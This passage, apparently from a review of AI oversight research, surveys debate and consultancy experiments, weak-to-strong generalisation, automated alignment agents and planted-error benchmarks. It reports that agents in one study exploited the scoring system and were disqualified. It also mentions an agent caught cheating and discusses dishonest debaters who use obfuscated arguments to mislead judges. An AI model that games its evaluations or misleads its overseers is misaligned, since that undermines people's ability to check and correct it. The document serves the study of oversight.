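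They suggest that these results may underrate debate because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates, so some practice at judging might help. But the debaters had been trained to be honest, which may have made the dishonest side easier to beat. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate here too, but the effect was much smaller than in the earlier work on QuALITY.

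Ordinary consultancy is easy to beat, so Kenton and colleagues also looked at open consultancy, where the AI chooses which answer to argue for, and open debate, where one AI chooses an answer and another opposes it. Judges of open consultancy tended to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Judges of open debate rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones.

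This can lower overall accuracy even though the judge has become a better overseer. Let p again be the share of the AI's answers that are right. For every percentage point of right answers that debate causes a judge to reject, it must catch

p / (1 − p)

extra percentage points of wrong answers to break even. The AI picked the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, so debate had to gain more than seven points on wrong answers for each point it lost on right ones. Open consultancy did have the higher overall accuracy on those questions.

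*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found larger benefits with newer models, and used open consultancy as its baseline. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Unlike a debater with an assigned side, the critic could agree with a solution it judged correct. The judge was a weaker model that could see the whole problem and the proposed solution.

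Macro-F1, the measure used to score judges, gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers, so a judge who always agrees scores badly. The table also shows how often judges who reached the correct verdict had done some of their own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change from open consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 98% |
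| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without testing it. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when both conditions hold. This is plausible, but the conditions always held or failed together in the five pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The first Qwen result also depends on the wording of the judge's instructions, since the gain fell to 7.3 points when the instructions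 were simpler.

These are the clearest signs that a critic can help a judge who has all the information. But almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rounds changed only 1% to 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairs, and Kenton and colleagues also found that three rounds were no better than one. The theory of debate relies on the later rounds, in which the debaters are supposed to break a disagreement into smaller and smaller parts until the judge can settle one directly. So far, the experiments mostly support giving the judge a single message from a good critic.

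### Judges who already have an opinion

Someone who has never heard of Si Pond has no reason to favour either answer. People judging AI research will often already have views, which a debater could exploit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues therefore recorded what people believed before and after each debate, and withheld no text. They collected 507 human decisions across five experiments, on ten scientific and technological subjects. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded some exploratory research and gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both sides.

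In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and their average confidence rose from 58% to 68%. Among 80 other judges who heard a single consultant, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.25% to 48.75%, but average confidence rose more, from 57% to 73%.

The final debate score is weak evidence by itself, because 92 judges who were all guessing would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The judges' changes of mind are better evidence. After debate, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 switched the other way. Since 54 of the 92 started out wrong, random switching would have produced about 13 or 14 corrections among those 23 changes. After consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

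AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and the larger models probably knew many of these facts already.

This explanation also affects how to read the human results. Nobody hid a text from the participants, but there was still an information gap. Claude had learned the history of supersonic flight, while the participants didn't know it and had been told not to look anything up. The experiment shows that debate can help people without verified quotations, but not that it helped them reason better about facts they already had.

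*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people held stronger views. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks. The AI debaters could cite relevant scientific sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

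Consultants persuaded judges of both right and wrong answers. Judges who started out wrong ended up right 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, while judges who started out right stayed right only 49% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Debate helped both sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs by about seven points, but its advantage over consultancy was statistically significant only for the mainstream group, because sceptics also improved after consultancy.

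Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debate, about the same as people. It scored 78.5% when they told it to adopt a participant's background and beliefs and showed the debaters that profile. But when Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 false beliefs in a similar way, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate. Good results with one AI judge are therefore weak evidence about another, even on similar-looking questions.

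### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate relies on the honest debater to point out what is wrong with a false argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described a case where this fails, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater makes a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can feasibly find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this a major obstacle to designing debates that provably work.

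Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and exactly one is false. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but no idea which step to attack. If the judge has time to examine only one step, and the honest debater picks it at random, the step has a 99% chance of being sound. If it is sound, the judge will probably side with the dishonest debater. A judge who rejected every argument of this kind would avoid the mistake but would also reject long arguments that are correct.

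It doesn't help much to ask how likely each step is. If each of the 100 steps has a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If each step has a 99.9% chance, the figure is about 90%. Whether the conclusion is probably false or probably true depends on a difference of less than one percentage point per step, which few people could judge reliably.

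Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. But a true claim succeeds only if the prover finds a stable way to break it up, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. The 100-step argument fails this requirement. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't tell them apart from false ones. No one knows how often this would happen with real research, but the frequency matters for the safety case some researchers have sketched for AI systems trained by debate.

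Irving has complained that later debate experiments lacked the statistical power to detect obfuscated arguments. The hidden-story experiments do look unsuited to detecting them. A debater can reread the whole story in half an hour, so someone can usually find the flaw in a false claim about it. If an obfuscated argument was possible on 2% of the questions, the 154 human debates that Michael and colleagues collected would have included about three such questions. Judges made about 25 mistakes overall, so three more or fewer would not have stood out.

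The debaters would also need to find these arguments. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest debater may have winning strategies that their participants never discovered. The researchers told the AI debaters in these experiments to argue for an answer but hadn't trained them over many debates to win. Programming problems are also a poor place to look for such arguments, because a critic can often refute a wrong program with a single input on which it fails. Elasky and colleagues say that the obfuscated arguments concern doesn't directly apply to their format, so their positive results can't settle it.

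### Where a good result carries over

The hidden-story experiments are most relevant to work that is too long to read but easy to understand in small pieces, such as METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Two AI agents could argue over whether another agent had cheated, while software checked their quotations from the logs. A person could then read only the important lines. This would be better at showing that an agent had cheated than that none had, since no quotation can prove that the rest of the logs contain no cheating. To conclude that no agent had cheated, the person would have to trust that the accusing agent had searched properly.

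The results of Elasky and colleagues are more relevant to a safety analysis that reviewers can read in full. They recommend testing whether the critic is better than the judge before relying on debate, which is sensible, but the test requires an answer key. A company could run it on programming problems, find that the critic has a large advantage, and then use the same critic to review a conclusion about whether its next model is safe. If the critic shares a mistaken assumption with the model that wrote the analysis, it may have no advantage on that question, and nobody would have the answers needed to find out.

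Most of the other experiments also use the answer key before the debate begins. The tester picks one right answer and one wrong answer, then assigns a debater to each, so one debater always argues for the right answer. Testers can't guarantee this when the answer is unknown. If two AI systems debate whether a safety problem comes from the training data or the reward, and the real cause is something else, the judge can follow the debate well and still choose a wrong answer.

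## What does a weak AI model training a stronger one show?

Debate and critique are meant to improve the overseer's judgement. Other researchers assume that the overseer will make mistakes and study what a more capable model learns from training on the overseer's labels. In the worst case, the model reproduces the mistakes. But it may already know how to do the task from its earlier training, so that the flawed labels only need to show it which task people have in mind. It could then end up better at the task than the overseer.

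OpenAI tested this idea on language models. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human overseer with a small model and trained a much larger model on the small model's answers. The large model usually became more accurate than the small one, a result they called weak-to-strong generalisation. Unlike sandwiching, the experiment needs no human participants, so researchers can repeat it cheaply with any two models and any task that has known answers.

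### Three training runs

The design has three steps:

1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers to a task, then use it to label a new set of examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. They train a large model, the strong student, on those labels. It never sees the correct ones.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model could do with perfect supervision.

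Testers then score all three on new questions. The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak),

where "weak-to-strong" is the student's accuracy and "weak" is the supervisor's. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that is no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct answers has a PGR of 1. The figure is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

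A high PGR can still leave many errors. With the same supervisor and ceiling, a student with a PGR of 0.9 still gets 13% of the questions wrong. The ceiling may also be low. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on classifying Amazon reviews in which the supervisor scored 66.3%, the ceiling was 70.8%, and the best student scored 70.2%. The student's PGR was 0.86, but it got about 30% of the reviews wrong. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is this narrow, a change of one percentage point in the student's accuracy moves the PGR by more than 0.2, so a little luck can change the PGR a lot.

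An overseer on a real task could not calculate a PGR. Suppose the student in the 75% example is answering yes-or-no questions and disagrees with its supervisor on 25 out of every 100. Since the student gets 15 more right than the supervisor, it must be right on 20 of those 25 and wrong on 5. Judged by the supervisor's answers, all 25 look like the student's mistakes, and only the tester, who has the correct answers, can tell that the training worked.

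### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task: 22 sets of language questions with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move, and reward modelling, the step in training on human feedback where a model learns to predict which answers people prefer.

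Results were best on the language tasks. PGR was often above 50% for the largest students, and it was more than 20% even with very weak supervisors. Larger students also recovered more of the gap, a desirable trend for a method meant for models far more capable than people.

In chess, PGR fell as the student grew for any given supervisor, the opposite of what someone would have predicted from the language tests alone. PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors.

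In reward modelling, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further improvements.

These figures are three years old and come from models well behind current ones, but the basic effect has held up on open models. The research group EleutherAI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, and the larger model beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve.

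### Getting the student to disagree

Training rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a capable enough student should learn to copy its supervisor perfectly, and the PGR would be zero. The method therefore depends on the student learning the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues saw signs of this race during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the examples. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points. But finding that moment requires correct answers, so they described stopping there as cheating and used it only to show how much the student lost by imitating errors.

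Their most successful fix was a confidence loss, which rewards the student partly for sticking to its own opinion. Instead of training it to match the supervisor's label, they trained it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own verdict,

where α is usually 0.5 and the student's verdict is rounded to yes (1) or no (0). Suppose the supervisor puts the chance that an answer is correct at 30% and the student puts it at 80%. Ordinary training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With the confidence loss, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student can go on believing that the answer is correct.

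With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. A supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, could bring GPT-4 close to the performance of GPT-3.5. For smaller students, the confidence loss made results slightly worse.

Later tests with open models had more mixed results. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter model on three of the same language tasks.

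| Task | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR | PGR with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 0.04 | −0.11 |

The confidence loss helped on SciQ and CosmosQA but left the BoolQ student worse than its supervisor. EleutherAI also found it helped on 16 of 21 datasets, though the overall gain was small enough to be chance. Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit with models of the sizes EleutherAI used.

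The BoolQ result points to the risk of strengthening whatever the student is already confident about. The confidence loss works only as well as the student's confidence predicts whether it is right. To be more selective, Lang and colleagues used other datasets with known answers to train the student to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When it was probably right, they trained it on its own answer, and otherwise they used an adjusted version of the supervisor's label. This raised the PGR to 0.65 on SciQ, 0.35 on CosmosQA and 0.15 on BoolQ. The students still got 17%, 25% and 31% of the questions wrong, compared with 7% to 10% for the ceiling models.

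Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, an old proposal for overseeing very capable AI in small steps. People would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, use it to align a more capable one, and so on. In the chess experiment, a small model labelled data for a somewhat larger one, which labelled data for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. This worked better than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels, as one would expect, since chess results were good only when the gap between the two models was small. Bootstrapping brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling, where even small steps recovered little of the performance gap.

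### Two ways the real problem may be harder

A small language model is a convenient substitute for a human overseer, but a stronger model may be less likely to copy its mistakes than a human's. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, apparently because one model's quirks are hard for another to fit. Future models will have been trained on vast amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think. If a human overseer rewards a mistaken answer, "say what a human would say" may be an easy rule for the model to learn, and it would fit the training labels better than the truth does. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency.

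A mistake shared by experts could be a serious problem, as the aether example from physics shows. A model trained on nineteenth-century physics papers would have seen many references to the aether. If physicists of the time had then marked its answers, both the papers and the marks would have reinforced the mistaken belief that the aether existed.

The other difference is pretraining leakage. The students had already been trained on text by people who could do the tasks, perhaps including discussions of very similar questions, so the weak labels may have done little more than bring out what the students had already learned. Burns and colleagues found some support for this. The largest models could do many of the language tasks about as well after seeing five correct examples in a prompt as after full training. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out, because no human text contains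 it. A model might have learned it by trial and error instead.

They offered one piece of evidence that leakage doesn't fully explain the results. An old image classifier, AlexNet, supervised a newer vision model that had learned from unlabelled pictures and so had never seen a correct label. The student still did much better than AlexNet. Jeon and colleagues repeated this on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, where AlexNet scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling model 74.5%, which is a PGR of about 0.61. This shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having already seen the correct answers. But people are good at recognising a dog in a photograph, and the photograph contains everything needed to do it.

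Whether a student language model can beat its supervisor depends on how much pretraining the student has had. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 471 pretraining snapshots of two models as students. Each student had to predict which answers people would judge more helpful or less harmful. The earliest snapshots, such as the first 15 of 154 for one of the models, essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Results improved with further pretraining and then levelled off, which Yao and colleagues attribute to errors in the supervisor's labels.

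However, the experiment can't distinguish between two explanations. Pretraining may have given the students a general understanding that would also help on questions no person can answer. Or it may have included many examples of people judging what is helpful and harmful, which is the same task the students were tested on. Researchers could tell these apart by testing students on datasets built so that the easy ways of drawing out an answer fail.

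### When AI agents choose the method

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found far better ways of training a strong student than its researchers had (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and the researchers' best PGR was 0.23.

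Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. Each started with a different suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight given to different examples. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings, and they could submit results for scoring any number of times. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, their best method had a PGR of 0.97, meaning the student performed almost as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

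The researchers then applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and coding, where the task was to judge whether a solution was correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the results:

| Method | Chat preferences | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second best | Not given | 0.75 | Below zero |

The best method did well in mathematics but lost about half its benefit in coding, though it still had twice the PGR of the best method the researchers had tuned by hand. The second-best method made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the untrained student's own guesses, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

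Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. Held-out scores rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat data. The method estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong, partly by comparing the label with the student's own leaning, and then trains the student on corrected labels. On the production data, the student's leanings were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured these leanings too crudely, by asking only for a one-word choice between two answers. There is no evidence yet that the approach works at scale, though one attempt with one method can't show that it fails.

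### How answers leak into the choice of method

The agents never saw the correct answers, but for each submission the tester gave them a PGR calculated from those answers, and they kept the ideas that scored well. After enough rounds, the hidden answers have partly shaped the winning method, so a high score on them is no longer good evidence that the method works. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had essentially turned their test set into a validation set, which is data that researchers use to choose between methods.

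Luck alone can make a method look much better than it is. Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 70%. An agent tries 100 methods, each with a true accuracy of 62%, or a PGR of 0.2. On a test of 500 questions, chance typically shifts a measured score by about two percentage points. If these shifts are independent, the best of the 100 methods will score about 67% on average, which looks like a PGR of 0.7. On 500 new questions, that method's expected score drops back to 62%. In practice, the shifts are partly correlated when methods are tested on the same questions, which makes the effect smaller.

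The agents' 0.97 can't be mostly luck of this kind, because their best method also reached 0.94 in mathematics. A more likely problem is that the agents adapted their methods to features of the chat data and of these two models. Including some questions from a different source, as Wen and colleagues did, may not reveal this, because the agents received a score on those questions too. The agents also found ways to exploit the scoring system, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught doing this.

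Leakage can also occur when humans do the research. Burns and colleagues say they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development. To guard against leakage, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end of the project. AI agents make the problem worse mainly because they can try many more ideas.

Chen and colleagues used a stricter design in their later study of agents that fix known failures such as deception. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. The researchers then used a hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen method in simulated conversations they had not used to choose it. It beat the untrained model on almost every failure. The researchers also warn that the agents' best benchmark score is biased upwards, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy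 results.

When nobody knows the answers to a task, researchers can't use scores on that task to improve a method. They have to choose the method on other tasks and then use it on the real one without feedback. The closest thing to this in Anthropic's study is the transfer to mathematics and coding, although the researchers still allowed some retuning of each method's settings. Of the two methods they tried, one helped the student in both subjects and the other harmed it in one of them. A company with no answer key for coding would have seen excellent results from both methods on chat data, and could have foreseen the problem with the second only by understanding how the methods worked.

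### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of data it had trained on. Human overseers won't always have that advantage. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who is used to one type of scanner and misreads images from another. They trained supervisors on ordinary photographs, then had them label photographs degraded in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than its supervisor.

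They found a similar failure with more natural changes: wildlife cameras in new places, medical images from different hospitals, and satellite pictures from a different period. With ordinary training, the average PGR was only 1.8%. The students had plenty of room to improve, since supervisors averaged 46% and the ceiling averaged 81%.

The method held up better on text. When supervisors trained to judge helpfulness judged harmlessness instead, the PGR was 0.22, compared with 0.23 for supervisors trained on harmlessness. The students in the unfamiliar case had an advantage, because they had three times as many training examples. Still, the method doesn't always fail when the subject changes.

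Jeon and colleagues propose using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each one. Training starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree. With three supervisors, this method raised the average PGR on the three image tasks to 16%. It raised PGR to 59% in the harmlessness test. The student tended to give the most weight to the best supervisor, even without an answer key. This should help when some overseers handle unfamiliar material better than others. It offers less protection when they all make the same mistake, because they would agree on it and the student would learn it early. The supervisors in the main tests differed only in their random starting points, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety of human experts.

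More labels won't necessarily solve the problem. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analysed models that rely on a misleading clue. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can do well by using the background, but this fails for unusual pictures, such as a cow in a desert. The important quantities are the share of unusual pictures in the supervisor's training data and their share in the data it labels for the student. In their mathematical model, the student always beats its supervisor if the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference.

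The same thing could happen with AI research. Reviewers might learn to judge experiments from papers where certain shortcuts are harmless, then label experiments on a new kind of model where the same shortcuts are harmful. More of their labels would give the student more evidence for the wrong rule.

### Predicting when it will work

If researchers understood exactly why students outperform their supervisors, they might be able to predict when it will happen. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), existing theories assume that the student can represent more than its supervisor, that its training restrains it more strongly from fitting the labels, or that its training stops before it has absorbed all the supervisor's errors. In the paper's own model, the student does better than its supervisor in some ranges of settings and worse in others,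 and the boundary between them depends partly on how noisy the data are.

Some theoretical results give reasons to doubt the present methods. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, treat a strong model as a mixture of skills or concepts, and training as a way to change how often it uses each one. Under their assumptions, training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes, even if the strong model is asked to improve the labels first. They describe another procedure that would reach the right answer in principle, but they call it idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Other theorists have proved that weak training can succeed under different assumptions, so these results are best read as showing that success isn't guaranteed. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that,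 in practice, models trained with weak supervision still perform worse than models trained on correct answers, and proposes using a model's internal activity to decide which labels to trust.

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, also looked for warning signs in the student itself, studying questions on which it is confidently wrong and the supervisor is unsure. These errors are especially dangerous because the supervisor has no firm view with which to challenge the student, and an average accuracy score hides them. If the threshold for confidence is 20 percentage points from an even split, for example, an error counts when the student gives the right answer less than a 30% chance and the supervisor gives it between 30% and 70%. Osooli and colleagues call such cases "deception", but their measure doesn't show that a model meant to mislead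 anyone.

In four different training set-ups, these errors were most closely associated with the spread of the student's own scores. That could be useful on a task with no known answers, since measuring the spread doesn't require an answer key. But Osooli and colleagues needed an answer key to discover the association, and they tested it on only two sets of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

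EleutherAI's results suggest caution about assuming such a finding holds on a new task. Apart from the confidence loss, which may have helped slightly, none of the changes they tried helped consistently, and results varied greatly between datasets. They concluded that even when a model generalises as its developers hope, someone has to check this against answers more reliable than the human supervision used to train it.

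## Can hard tasks be built so that the tester knows the answer?

A tester can start from an answer and build a hard question around it. For example, the tester can choose two 500-digit prime numbers, have a computer multiply them almost instantly, and ask for the factors of the product. The tester already knows the answer, but no publicly known method could recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time on today's machines.

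Factoring is a poor test of oversight, though, because an overseer can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them. To build a task whose answer is hard to check, testers usually take a sound proof, program or paper, plant an error in it, and record what they changed. The overseer then has to decide whether the work is sound. Testers can make this harder by choosing a longer document or a subtler error, and they still know the answer.

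AI models can plant the errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), a model lists the main claims of a scientific paper and then rewrites part of the text to undermine one of them. It also returns the original passage and an explanation of the error, which together serve as the answer key. From 623 papers, GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025. Experts would need a very long time to find that many real errors.

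### Planted bugs in ChatGPT's code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to point out problems in ChatGPT's code. To test AI-written critiques, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also tried to ensure that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

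Knowing the bug made critiques much easier to score. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but they agreed far more on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Both models also reported more imaginary bugs than people did. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT by itself.

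McAleese and colleagues also used natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made on its own and a human rater had caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of this code to human ones 63% of the time. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, as expected in a set that contained only mistakes someone had already found. Many collections of natural errors likewise leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

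The planted bugs also affected what CriticGPT learned. Most of its training examples contained them, and one version learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A test made only of planted bugs would have rewarded those omissions.

In another experiment, the bugs were natural and the answer key didn't depend on anyone noticing them. McAleese and colleagues collected ChatGPT's solutions to hard programming contest problems and ran each one against the problem's tests. Contractors then saw one working and one failing solution and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. An early critic gave them no significant help. McAleese and colleagues suspect that it couldn't find the bugs, because they had sampled many solutions to get a few good ones but used only one critique of each. The good results on planted bugs therefore didn't carry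 over to natural bugs that were hard for people to find, but natural bugs may not be the cause, since the critic and the problems also differed from those in the main experiment.

### Rejecting an answer for the right reason

A planted error also lets the tester ask the overseer what is wrong. Suppose half of a set of 20-step solutions contain one false step each. A judge who flips a coin will give the right verdict half the time. If that judge also has to name the false step, and picks one at random, the chance of both rejecting a flawed solution and naming the right step is

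0.5 × 1/20 = 2.5%.

A judge who rejects everything catches every flawed solution but names the right step only 5% of the time.

Current models sometimes reject faulty work for the wrong reasons. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 AI reviewers whether pieces of chip-design code matched their specifications. Most of the bugs came from AI models' failed attempts to write the code. When reviewers correctly flagged a design as buggy, they identified the real defect 94% of the time. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41% of them. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a design with a faulty reset, but blamed a legal piece of code and never mentioned the reset.

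*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, with expert notes on their errors. Some errors were models' own mistakes, and experts or models instructed to add errors introduced the others. The table shows how often the best AI model and the human experts correctly described or located the error in flawed solutions.

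| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for wrong reasons | 40% | 26% |

The last row is the most worrying for oversight. It covers arguments that had the right conclusion about whether a program worked but a faulty explanation, and both models and people tended to miss the fault. Someone reviewing an AI's safety analysis could make the same mistake if they already believed its conclusion. But the experts disagreed with each other about these arguments, so some of the low scores may come from ambiguous cases.

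Naming the error is better evidence that a judge will succeed on new tasks than a correct verdict is. A judge might reject flawed solutions because they are longer or more awkwardly written, which would work until a flawed solution was short and clear. Identifying which step fails, and why, should still work in that case. Recchia and colleagues add that records of the errors can help explain why a method gets worse on harder questions. In a debate, for example, the debaters might still be finding real flaws that the judge can't follow, or they might have started to win with bad arguments. The verdicts could be the same in both cases.

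Explanations are harder to score than verdicts. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error. For one set of science questions, they gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it to identify the first error. It agreed with the person who had written the flaw only 79% of the time, so even an excellent judge might not get close to 100%. Mahmud found that AI graders favoured explanations from their own company's models, in one case by nine percentage points. To counter this, Mahmud used graders from different companies and checked suspicious cases by hand.

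### Planted errors and natural ones

The main objection to planted errors is that they may be hard in a different way from real ones. Mahmud tested this on 42 chip designs that each had a correct version, a version with a natural bug and a version with a planted one. A program made each planted bug by changing a single operator or value. Twelve models reviewed the designs, giving 504 verdicts on each kind of bug. They missed the natural bug in 28 verdicts (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 (1.8%). Ten of the 12 models missed more natural bugs than planted ones. The models rejected the correct version about equally often in both cases, so a greater general tendency to reject designs doesn't explain the difference.

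This is likely because a swapped operator stands out, while an AI's own bug sits in code that the AI wrote to look right. The threefold difference shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because the absolute numbers are small and the planted bugs were very simple. OpenAI's planted bugs, by contrast, were harder to find than its natural ones. Since even the direction of the difference depends on who planted the errors and how, no fixed correction can turn a score on planted errors into a score on natural errors.

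Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, compared planted and natural errors in scientific papers. For each of 257 papers, an AI model mapped how the claims and evidence supported each other. The researchers then planted contradictions at different distances from a main claim, assuming that errors further away matter less. Their own AI reviewer, which wrote four reviews of each paper, caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims and fewer of those further away.

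Teo and colleagues also tried papers that had been withdrawn with an explanation from their authors. The same system raised a problem similar to the one explained in 26% of these papers and the exact problem in 16%. Three other systems did worse. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the large drop came from the errors being natural instead of planted. The withdrawn papers were mostly theoretical mathematics and physics, while the planted errors were in papers about AI, which these systems were designed to review. Some of the explanations were also too vague to match reliably. Teo and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

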